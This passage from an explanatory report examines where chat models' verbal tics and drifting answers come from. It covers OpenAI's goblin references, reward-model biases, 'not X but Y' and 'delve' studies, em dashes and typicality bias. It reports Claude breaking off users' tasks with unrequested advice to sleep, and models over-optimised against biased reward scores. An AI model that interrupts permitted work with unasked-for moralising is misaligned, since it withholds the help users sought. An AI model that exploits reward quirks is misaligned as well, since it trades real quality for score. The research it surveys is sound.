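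OpenAI also reported how much use of the words had increased, but not how common they were. A rise of 175% could take a word from 4 replies in a million to 11 in a million, or from 4 in a thousand to 11 in a thousand. Most users would never notice the first change, but a regular user would probably notice the second. The reported increases also don't separate tics from ordinary uses. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* points out that "gremlin" is an old term for a mysterious technical fault, so a programming assistant that calls a bug a gremlin may be using a standard expression.

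It is also unclear when the habit started. OpenAI concedes that it may have begun before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, dates the creatures to the release of GPT-4o in 2024, although its writer suspects that some of the chats used GPT-4.5. The writer had assumed that OpenAI was deliberately imitating the humour of Tumblr, a blogging site whose users call themselves goblins and gremlins, and mentions a reported 2024 deal to train OpenAI's models on Tumblr posts.

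An earlier start would not contradict OpenAI's account, because something else must have produced the first mentions of goblins before training could reward them. Text from the web is an obvious candidate. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This is a reasonable argument that the web didn't cause the later growth, but the web could still be the original source.

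The start of a habit is also hard to date when the model already uses the words involved. Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded particular habits and checked how much the apparent starting point depended on their threshold for calling a habit established. In the health run with favoured words, the starting point varied only from training step 91 to 95. In the instruction-following run, where the model had used some of the favoured words from the beginning, it varied from step 115 to 161.

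The evidence that the habit spread is also incomplete. Equal relative growth with and without the Nerdy prompt is consistent with the habit spreading from one condition to the other, but a second influence that favoured goblins under every prompt could produce the same pattern. The audit makes a second influence less likely, because the Nerdy reward stood out from the other signals. OpenAI claims only that the evidence, taken together, suggests transfer from the Nerdy training.

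A controlled retraining would be more convincing. OpenAI could train two copies of a model on identical data, give only one the Nerdy reward, and count creatures in ordinary replies. To test the loop, it could fine-tune two more copies on the reused answers, removing the goblins from the answers given to one of them. It has published neither experiment, and both would be expensive with a large model. The bias in the reward is well documented, its spread to other replies is probable, and the contribution of the reused answers is plausible but unmeasured.

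### Claude's advice to go to sleep

In May 2026, Claude users were complaining about a different interruption, in which Claude would break off from a task to tell them to get some rest. Hundreds of people had reported this on Reddit over several months, according to *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Claude told one user to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another often received the advice at about 8:30 a.m., with a promise to continue the next day. Some people found the messages thoughtful and others found them annoying.

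Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" and hoped the company would fix it in future models. According to IBM (2026), he also said Claude sometimes tells him to sleep during the day and can be too "coddling". The advice to sleep is mildly moralising as well.

McAllister didn't explain where the habit came from, but others have proposed at least five causes. The table pairs each one with a finding that would support it.

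| Proposed cause | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic trained Claude to care about users' wellbeing | The advice becomes common only after that part of training |
| Anthropic wants to save computing power | Claude's instructions or rewards favour ending long conversations |
| Claude repeats phrases from its training text | The model already gives similar advice before any chat training |
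| A hidden system prompt encourages the advice | The advice stops when the same model runs without that prompt |
| The conversation has nearly filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once | The advice becomes more common as conversations grow longer |

IBM connects the wellbeing theory to Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic tells the model to pay attention to users' wellbeing and avoid encouraging excessive use. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers this theory unlikely, because Claude doesn't receive information about how much a person uses it. But a model could learn to make kind remarks about rest without knowing anything about the user's habits, if training rewarded them. Something similar happened in Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, where too much training spread comforting boilerplate through the model's replies.

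Quiroz-Gutierrez also doubts that Anthropic was trying to save computing power, because the company had just arranged to get much more of it. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggests that Claude is repeating its training text, which includes many books about people's need for sleep. This could explain why Claude can produce the phrases, but not why Claude in particular overuses them, since other chat models were presumably trained on similar books.

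Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested both the system prompt and the context window as possible causes. Some Reddit users favour a version of the context-window theory in which the model tries to end a conversation before its length causes mistakes. This theory is the easiest for outsiders to test, since they could send the same requests in short and long conversations and count how often the advice appears. It would also explain bedtime messages in the morning, because the trigger would be the conversation's length rather than the time of day.

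None of these explanations is established, and more than one could be true. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an explanation since McAllister's post. Outsiders also guessed about the goblins before OpenAI's report. One suggestion was that models keep repeating a few vivid tricks when they try too hard to write well. Only OpenAI had the reward scores and training data needed to test such guesses, and only Anthropic has them for Claude.

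### The model that turned stories into weddings

Before the goblins, a reward seems to have pushed another subject, weddings, into unrelated text. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 online essay, repeats an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. He and his colleagues had accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model that scored how positive a text was. Whatever opening the model received, its continuation ended up describing a wedding party.

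Most of the stories led up to the wedding sensibly, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding party. A score for positive feeling doesn't depend on whether a wedding suits the story, so training on this score alone does little to keep a model on the subject. The goblin reward was one small influence among many, which may be why ChatGPT usually answered the question and added a goblin, rather than abandoning the question.

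The anecdote is weak evidence because it is second-hand, the essay introduces it as "something like this", and it comes without numbers or sample texts. Christiano's group had also tried only openings from a collection of fiction, and a wedding fits more easily into a story than into a reply about tax.

The essay's wider argument was that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) caused the narrow, repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Its author later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF, and added a prominent correction. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and could not reproduce the results. In some cases, models with RLHF gave more varied answers than models without chat training. The correction doesn't affect the wedding story, which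 concerns another model, but it shows how easily people can blame a familiar training method for a habit with another cause.

### Similar symptoms with other causes

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

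The immediate cause was an instruction in the prompt of the Grok bot on X. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process and that xAI reversed it. SpaceDaily reported that the company also promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring. Grok had told one user that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, which was broadly consistent with xAI's statement, although a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is not reliable evidence.

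Mother Jones compared the goblins with this incident, and a user who saw one odd reply would have had trouble telling whether a prompt or training had caused it. How long the behaviour lasted is a better clue. Grok's fixation lasted a few hours, whereas the goblin references increased over months and across several models, and continued after the developer removed the personality that had encouraged them. A prompt can change a model's behaviour immediately, and its direct effect ends when the prompt is removed. A habit in the weights remains until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

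Developers can also produce a fixation by directly changing a model's internal activations, without further training or a special prompt. In 2024, Anthropic did this to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet, which then kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, and let the public talk to it for a day. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

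Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a combination of artificial neurons that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. Researchers turned up the strength of this combination while the model was running, without fine-tuning it or adding a system prompt. This showed that a single overactive concept is enough to produce irrelevant references. Training on a biased reward might strengthen a concept such as "goblin" in a similar way, but OpenAI's published investigation reported on its model's outputs, rewards and training data, not on its internal activity.

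## Where do stock phrases come from?

One of the invented egg replies contained the sentence "A perfect egg isn't just about time, it's about balance." The user had never suggested that eggs were only about time, so there was no mistake to correct. People ordinarily use this construction to clear up real misunderstandings, so counting how often a model uses it can't show how often the model uses it badly.

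Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin version, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which Chinese commentators also cite as a sign of machine writing. They measured how often chat models use the phrase and judged whether each use was needed. They then looked for the source of the phrase in reward models, training stages and preference data.

### A test for unneeded corrections

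Suppose a model tells someone with a slow computer that the bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk. If the user has said that a new CPU made no difference, the correction is useful. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the model is rejecting an idea that it introduced itself. If the answer has already ruled out the CPU, the sentence repeats that point.

Peng and colleagues turned these distinctions into a decision tree, drawing on Grice's maxims of relation and quantity. An annotator works through four questions in order:

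1. Is the correction false, does it credit someone with a view they don't hold, or does it otherwise disrupt the sense? If so, the use is defective.
2. Does the sentence really reject one thing and put another in its place?
3. Does anything in the context, apart from the sentence itself, give a reason to reject X?
4. Does rejecting X add anything that the answer has not already settled?

A use is needed if it passes all four questions. If it fails any of the last three, it is unneeded, though still correct. In the computer example, the unprompted remark about the CPU fails the third question, and the repeated correction fails the fourth.

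### How often models use the phrase

The researchers gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and collected 5,285 valid answers. Their human reference consisted of community answers, examination answers, student essays and role-played dialogue.

| Source | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters | Compared with human texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 times |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 times |
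| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 times |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 times |
| Human texts | 0.94 | 1 |

The human texts contained only 38 uses, so chance alone could put the human rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3. Even the top of that range is well below the lowest model's rate. A bigger concern is that the people and the models answered different prompts. The human rate varied from 0.2 in professional tasks to 1.3 in general questions, so the mix of tasks affects the comparison, although the researchers gave the same four kinds of task equal weight for people and models.

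Claude Sonnet 5.5 then applied the decision tree to 307 of the models' uses, and people audited its labels. Of these uses, 45.9% were needed, 52.8% were unneeded and 1.3% were defective. Most of the unneeded ones either rejected something that the context gave no reason to reject (24.1% of all uses) or repeated a correction already made (28.0% of all uses). The repeated corrections typically came about 86% of the way through an answer, and a third of them followed a cue such as "in summary". Many probably occur because models tend to restate their main point at the end.

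Of 33 human uses, 11 (33.3%) were unneeded. With so few cases, the true share could easily be 20% or 50%. The labelling also differed, because OpenAI's Codex labelled the human uses and nobody audited its labels. Some of the gap between 33.3% and 52.8% could therefore come from differences in labelling rather than in writing.

The labels involve a lot of judgement. Two students with a background in linguistics labelled the same 100 cases and agreed on 77% of them. The paper describes their chance-corrected agreement as moderate but prints a value of 0.077, which would mean almost none. The printed figure may be a mistake, because the value would be about 0.54 if both students had used "needed" and "unneeded" about equally often.

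Combining the densities with the shares gives a rough estimate that the models produced unneeded uses at about 4 to 15 times the human rate, and needed uses at about 2 to 7 times. The models probably did not have that many more misunderstandings to correct than people did. The prompts may have led to more corrections, or a model may create the need for them by raising X earlier in its own answer.

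The English evidence is more mixed. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compared three sizes of Claude with human texts in seven genres, counting "not X, but Y" and similar constructions. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal questions and answers, the models used them 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The other five genres showed no significant difference, and Boggia notes that neither of these results would remain significant after a strict correction for running seven tests.

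Boggia's human rates may also be too high. When people checked an Italian version of the detector, 82% of its hits in model-written text were real corrections, but only 17% of its hits in human text were. If the English version has the same weakness, the models overuse the construction more than measured.

### Do reward models and judges like it?

To test whether training might reward the phrase, Peng and colleagues made two edited versions of each answer, one that reversed the order to "Y, not X" and one that kept only Y. They scored the versions with five open reward models. Where the phrase was unneeded, three models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original above the reordered version in 68.3% to 76.8% of comparisons, excluding ties. ArmoRM had a weaker preference for the original, and InternLM2 preferred the reordered version.

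An edited sentence may fit its paragraph less well than the original, so some preference for the original could be reasonable. The researchers therefore looked separately at pairs whose two versions another language model had scored the same on every general measure of quality. The same three reward models still preferred the original in 73.1% to 78.3% of untied pairs, though each figure comes from only about 40 to 50 such pairs.

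Deleting X gave different results. Among the pairs matched for quality, FsfairX, Skywork and ArmoRM scored the original higher about 69% of the time, while OffsetBias and InternLM2 did so close to half the time. Deletion also removes information, so this comparison is harder to interpret. Neither comparison measures the size of the bonus needed for the odds formula.

Two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also compared the versions, on a scale where 1 means a strong preference for keeping the phrase and 0.5 means a tie. Claude's average score was 0.630 when the context gave no reason to reject X and 0.632 when the phrase was needed. GPT-6.1 Sol's preference was much weaker, at 0.519 when the context gave no reason to reject X, but it didn't distinguish needed from unneeded uses either.

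Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also produced the labels, so it could evidently apply the distinction when asked, at least well enough for an audited dataset. Yet the distinction made no difference to its verdicts on overall quality. In one case, an article about Lionel Messi's World Cup title said he had won "not because he finally won" but because of twenty years of sacrifice. The judge called the sentence's logic slightly odd but still preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately. A model trained on preference labels from such a judge could pick up the same habit.

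### From base model to preference training

Peng and colleagues also compared saved copies of open models from successive training stages. They gave the same 1,061 prompts to 12 copies from five families, all with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how the number of uses per 10,000 characters changed, this time counting characters of every kind.

| Model family | Base model to SFT | SFT to DPO |
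|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no copy tested |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no copy tested |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no copy tested |

All seven changes were increases, and in both families with a DPO copy, use of the phrase rose more at DPO than at SFT. But the increases were small. Tülu's rise at the DPO stage was one extra use in about 65,000 characters. Ten of the twelve copies used the phrase less than 0.5 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, about half the human rate or lower. These open models therefore don't reproduce the commercial models' heavy use of the phrase.

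Some of the SFT results are also fragile. The figures include answers cut off at the length limit, and excluding those answers turns OLMo's rise from base to SFT into a fall. Much of MiMo's density comes from answers that repeat the phrase many times. Neither problem is reported for the DPO rises, but there are only two such rises.

If DPO spreads the phrase because the preference data favour it, preferred answers should contain it more often than rejected ones. The researchers checked 648,868 pairs from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 datasets. In Tülu 3, the phrase appeared in 86 preferred answers and 75 rejected ones (14.7% more). In OLMo 2, it appeared in 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones (26.5% more). Nearly all of Tülu 3's prompts also occur in the OLMo 2 data, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

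The advantage disappears after adjusting for answer length and the share of Chinese text. The phrase then multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by 0.947 in Tülu (95% interval 0.673 to 1.332) and by 1.040 in OLMo (0.839 to 1.289), where 1 means no effect. The labels may have favoured longer answers that happened to contain the phrase.

The source of the rise during DPO is therefore unclear. The preference data might favour some broader quality, such as emphasis, that brings the phrase with it. The data might also favour the English construction, which a search for the Mandarin phrase would miss. Peng and colleagues tested neither possibility and present the whole comparison as observational. They suggest retraining a model on preference pairs that differ only in the phrase.

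### "Delve" and other favourite words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, studied a better-known habit, the overuse of certain words. They searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause such as a new disease. Twenty-one of these words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", were also more common in abstracts written by GPT-3.5 than in those written by people.

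Juzek and Ward found that the words were far less common in Wikipedia, news text and research abstracts than in GPT-3.5's writing, so imitation of such text is unlikely to explain them. Some commentators had suggested that "delve" came from raters who speak Nigerian English, but they found no support for this in a collection of regional varieties of English.

Juzek and Ward's evidence that preference training contributes to stock phrases came from comparing Llama 2 with and without chat training. They measured each version's uncertainty when predicting abstracts word by word. The base model's uncertainty was about the same for GPT-3.5's abstracts as for human ones (1.633 against 1.616), while the chat model's was lower for GPT-3.5's (0.886 against 1.051). Chat training had evidently moved Llama towards GPT-3.5's style, but the test covers all the wording in the abstracts, not just stock phrases,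 and Llama's chat training included SFT as well as preference training. An online study of human preferences was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have grown wary of abstracts that open with "delve".

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how the base and chat-tuned versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 human abstracts. The chat-tuned version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, but the 0.6 represents only one or two occurrences, so the size of that increase is unreliable.

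The researchers then tested whether people like such words. They generated many abstracts from the same notes and paired each version containing many of the words Llama had learned to favour with one of similar length containing few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because developers often hire raters there. In the 4,039 ratings left after excluding inattentive participants, people chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

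A preference this slight could still matter. It corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1, which multiplies the odds by 2.6 when β is 0.1. But "underscore" became about 29 times as common, which would require a β of about 0.03 or several rounds of training. The true requirement is probably an even lower β or more rounds, because the preference was for abstracts with several of the words, and any single word presumably contributed less.

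"Nuanced" fits even less well. Raters chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. People may have learned to dislike the word because chatbots overuse it, in which case raters from before chatbots became common might have chosen differently. Juzek and Ward had excluded "delve" and the other notorious words for this reason, so the experiment doesn't test them.

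The two studies are consistent with preference training as a cause, but they don't establish it. Juzek and Ward considered SFT an unlikely source of the extra words because earlier work had not implicated it. Peng and colleagues' results weaken that assumption, since the Mandarin phrase tended to become more common during SFT too.

### Em dashes

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) attributes the em dash habit to Markdown, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type in plain text. Training data includes large amounts of text from programming sites and discussion forums, which use Markdown heavily. Markdown uses dashes to mark list items and divide sections. Freeburg's theory is that models learn to put dashes between ideas, and keep using em dashes in plain prose because they are also ordinary punctuation. Preference training then amplifies the habit if raters like text that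 looks well organised.

Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first with no further instructions and then with an instruction to write prose without Markdown.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | With Markdown forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
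| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Five of the models were at more than twice that average, but none exceeded the highest value for a human essay.

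The instruction removed almost all headings, lists and bold type from every model's essays, but em dashes persisted in several. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words in a further test that explicitly banned them. These results fit Freeburg's theory, but also any other explanation in which em dashes are a deeply ingrained stylistic habit. Across the twelve models, those that used more Markdown tended to use more em dashes, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was a clear exception, with many em dashes and little Markdown, as was Llama 3.1 8B, with some Markdown and no em dashes.

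The claim about amplification has less support. Freeburg could compare versions from before and after chat training only for Llama 3.1 8B, where the em dash rate fell from 0.49 per 1,000 words, based on four em dashes in total, to zero. No base models were available for the GPT and Claude models that use the most em dashes, so Freeburg inferred the amplification from differences between companies. Those differences could come from SFT data or any other part of training.

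Freeburg concedes that the theory is difficult to disprove, because it explains a high rate by amplification and a low one by suppression. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer and blogger, suggests instead that models learned their heavy use of em dashes from digitised nineteenth-century books. Developers seem able to change the rate, whatever its origin. GPT-5.4 used about an eighth as many em dashes as GPT-4.1, and Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had adjusted their frequency in ChatGPT.

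### A preference for familiar text

The explanations involving preference training so far require raters to like a particular word, phrase or punctuation mark. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a more general cause, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer familiar things, and Zhang and colleagues argue that raters likewise favour familiar text. They report finding this bias in preference datasets.

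According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to favour answers that are more probable under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more labels wouldn't remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would have it too.

The effect on training follows from the solution given earlier. Suppose that the reward for an answer includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, and write *r*₀ for the rest of the reward. Substituting this into the solution gives

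$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_0(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If α is above zero, the exponent is above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare answers rarer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model begins 28% of its replies with its favourite opening and 8% with each of nine others. If α is 0.1, a rater would choose the favourite over any given alternative only about 53% of the time. If β is also 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the favourite's share rises to 58%. If β is 0.05 instead, the share rises to 83%. The bias would have promoted whichever opening the model already used most, even if raters had no special liking for it.

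This could explain why a fairly arbitrary phrase such as "Great question!" becomes dominant. It explains words like "nuanced" less well, because the Llama base model rarely wrote them and the bias would normally make them even rarer. They would need another source, such as the SFT examples or a preference for words that sound scholarly.

Typicality bias would also reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared copies of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different stages of post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety.

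| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest single loss of variety in both versions that used it, before any preference training. The Think version's SFT examples came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that imitating so few sources narrowed its answers. The Instruct version learned from a broader mixture and lost more variety at the DPO stage than the Think version did. However, its SFT started from the already narrowed Think model, so the two versions are not independent tests of how the data affects variety. The RL-Zero copies went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all their variety.

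Some of the lost variety was undesirable, because a model's answers become more alike when it stops giving wrong ones. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained after the researchers removed incorrect answers, but on a test of following instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63% of their variety, but their stories still beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

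A model's answers can become more alike in meaning without becoming more repetitive in wording. For the Think version's stories, the measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while the measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The study also compared answers to the same prompt, whereas a verbal tic recurs across different prompts. Its results show that imitation alone can narrow a model's output considerably, but not where any particular phrase came from.

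Training does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some combinations of model and dataset produced answers that varied more than the texts the researchers wanted them to match.

### What is known about current models

Wu and colleagues reviewed evidence on the latest models from eight developers and found mostly company statements and users' impressions. In September 2026, OpenAI published examples of how it had reduced stock terms and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but didn't say how often they had occurred. Users in one discussion of xAI's Grok 4.7 complained of long preambles, recurring vocabulary and strained metaphors. Some users of Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reported clearer or less formulaic prose than in earlier versions. These posts can help researchers decide what to measure, but people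 often used different tasks and prompts, and many left out the replies they were describing.

Peng and colleagues fill part of this gap by including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which were both current in October 2026. But all five commercial models they studied were smaller and cheaper, so the results may not apply to models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. They also studied only one phrase in one language.

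For each habit, Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of replies that contain it and the share in which it is unwarranted. They also recommend recording exactly when the replies were collected. On 25 September 2026, three days after launching MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it, under the same name, with a version less prone to repeating the same tool call. Someone who tested the model before and after that date could have measured two different models without knowing it.

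## Why do answers drift from the question?

An answer can stay on one subject and still drift. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant includes replies from the old and new models to the question "why can't i find love in san francisco". Both replies stay on dating in San Francisco but go well beyond the question, and the new one includes a claim about the user that the displayed question doesn't support.

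Drift over a conversation usually starts when the user explains a task bit by bit and the model guesses the rest too early, then builds its later answers on that guess. Researchers have measured this much more thoroughly than drift within one answer.

### Two replies about San Francisco

GPT-5.2 Instant followed its opening reassurance with six numbered sections. Five are about the city: a surplus of men, long working hours, people who expect to leave soon, dating apps and high standards. The sixth is about the user, who might be attracting emotionally unavailable people or looking in the wrong places.

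GPT-5.3 Instant dropped the opening line but wrote nine numbered sections and a conclusion. Some sections overlap, such as the first and fifth, which are both about people in the city being slow to settle for a partner. By the seventh, on why dating is harder for "high-quality people", the reply has moved from the user's difficulty to that of thoughtful, selective people in general. The most direct answer comes near the end, where the reply attributes the problem to city culture, timing, the people one happens to meet and chance.

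The eighth section of the reply lists what the user wants from relationships, "based on how you talk about relationships", although the displayed question is only eight words long. In the ninth, the model tells the user, "You're actually moving to New York soon". OpenAI doesn't say whether the model made these details up or took them from an earlier conversation or a stored profile. If they came from either source, the remark about New York could be the most useful one in the reply.

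The rest could count as thoroughness, since the question was broad. Another example in the announcement is clearer. Asked about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball off-season, GPT-5.2 Instant explained at length why Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets mattered. According to OpenAI, that deal belonged to the previous off-season, so the reply, though orderly and confident, answered a different question. GPT-5.3 Instant chose Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers. OpenAI used this pair to illustrate better use of web results, so the cause may have been out-of-date information rather than preference training.

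### How a reward could ignore the question

Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same question and are usually on topic, so relevance seldom decides which one people prefer. A reward model can therefore predict many of the choices from the answers alone. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, gives the example of a dataset in which the longer answer is preferred 80% of the time. A reward model could reach 80% accuracy on it by counting tokens, without using the question.

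Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, argue that ordinary training does neglect the question. They divide the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related part, which also depends on the question. If the prompt-related part were zero, the solution to the training objective would become

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{free}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

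The question *x* now affects the answer only through the starting model, π_ref. Like the constant bonus for the sign-off, such a reward favours the same features whatever the user asks.

The starting model rarely answers a completely different question, so training on a reward that doesn't depend on the prompt would tend to add asides and extra sections long before it produced answers on another subject. Very strong training could still produce such answers, as the anecdote about the wedding stories suggests.

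### Removing or swapping the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models depend on the question. They used four reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model scored them, and the researchers checked how often the highest-scoring solution was correct. They then repeated the scoring with the question deleted, and again with a question from a different problem in its place.

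The table gives the average percentage of correct picks over four sets of problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions per problem for the Skywork rows, and a much weaker Llama model wrote 8 for the others.

| Reward model | One solution, no selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
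| Llama, 8B, trained on final answers | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, 8B, trained on individual steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

(The paper prints 64.7 in place of 64.5, but its four scores average 64.5.)

Deleting the question did fairly little harm to selection. In the third row, selection gained 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models score solutions mainly on coherence. The Skywork rows are weaker evidence, because selection gained only two or three points there even with the question.

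Giving the reward model the wrong question hurt results more than leaving it out, and eliminated the whole gain in both Llama rows. These models do use the question, since a reward model that ignored it would have picked the same solution whichever question it received. They can probably manage without it because a worked solution repeats much of the problem, including its numbers. The test also provides little evidence about drift, since all the candidates were attempts at the same problem and the reward model had no off-topic answer to reject.

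Reward models for chat appear to be good at detecting whether an answer fits its question. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models score answers from HelpSteer2, a public set of rated replies, each under its own prompt and four random prompts. The answer's own prompt gave the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, against 20% by chance. When they substituted the same stock reply for every answer, the result fell to chance, so the reward models were responding to the match between prompt and answer. Pairing an answer with a related prompt that asked for something else also lowered its score, by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations on average.

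The training method affects how much a reward model penalises an answer paired with the wrong prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on the same answers, some with numerical ratings and some with the Bradley-Terry formula, which compares pairs of answers. A random wrong prompt lowered the score by about 2.8 standard deviations in the models trained on ratings and 2.0 in those trained on comparisons. This fits the idea that comparing two answers to the same question teaches a model less about relevance, although the researchers caution that the difference doesn't follow from the mathematics of the two methods.

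These chat reward models therefore clearly take the question into account, but an answer that drifts is rarely an answer to a random question. The nine-section reply about San Francisco would probably score much higher under its own question than under four others. A more useful test would compare the reply's scores with and without its last three sections. Xu and colleagues shortened solutions in a similar way, and cutting the second half often changed the scores more than deleting the question did. But that half contained the end of the working and the final answer rather than a digression. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to testing drift when they found that reward models chose padded answers far more often than people did, but padding can repeat a point without leaving the subject.

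Neither Xu and colleagues nor Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether a chat model trained on such scores drifts more, so the link between weak use of the question and drifting answers is conjecture. The best evidence that reward training can make answers less relevant is the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which training against a rubric made answers more complete but less relevant. However, the reward in that experiment came from a model using a checklist, not from human preference data.

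### Closing offers and follow-up questions

Both San Francisco replies end by asking the user for more information. OpenAI's announcement shows four pairs of replies, and six of the eight end with an offer or a question. The other two are poems. GPT-5.3 Instant does this as often as GPT-5.2 Instant, and after the baseball answer it offered to explain why the off-season had "felt quieter than expected".

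Some of these endings are useful. If a user asks for the path of an arrow, a question about the bow is part of the task, because the calculation requires the arrow's speed. An offer to explain something the user has shown no interest in is closer to drift, because it invites them to change the subject. In October 2026, a magazine column in the Hindustan Times complained that chatbots never stop asking whether people need more information, but the column is an opinion piece and has no figures.

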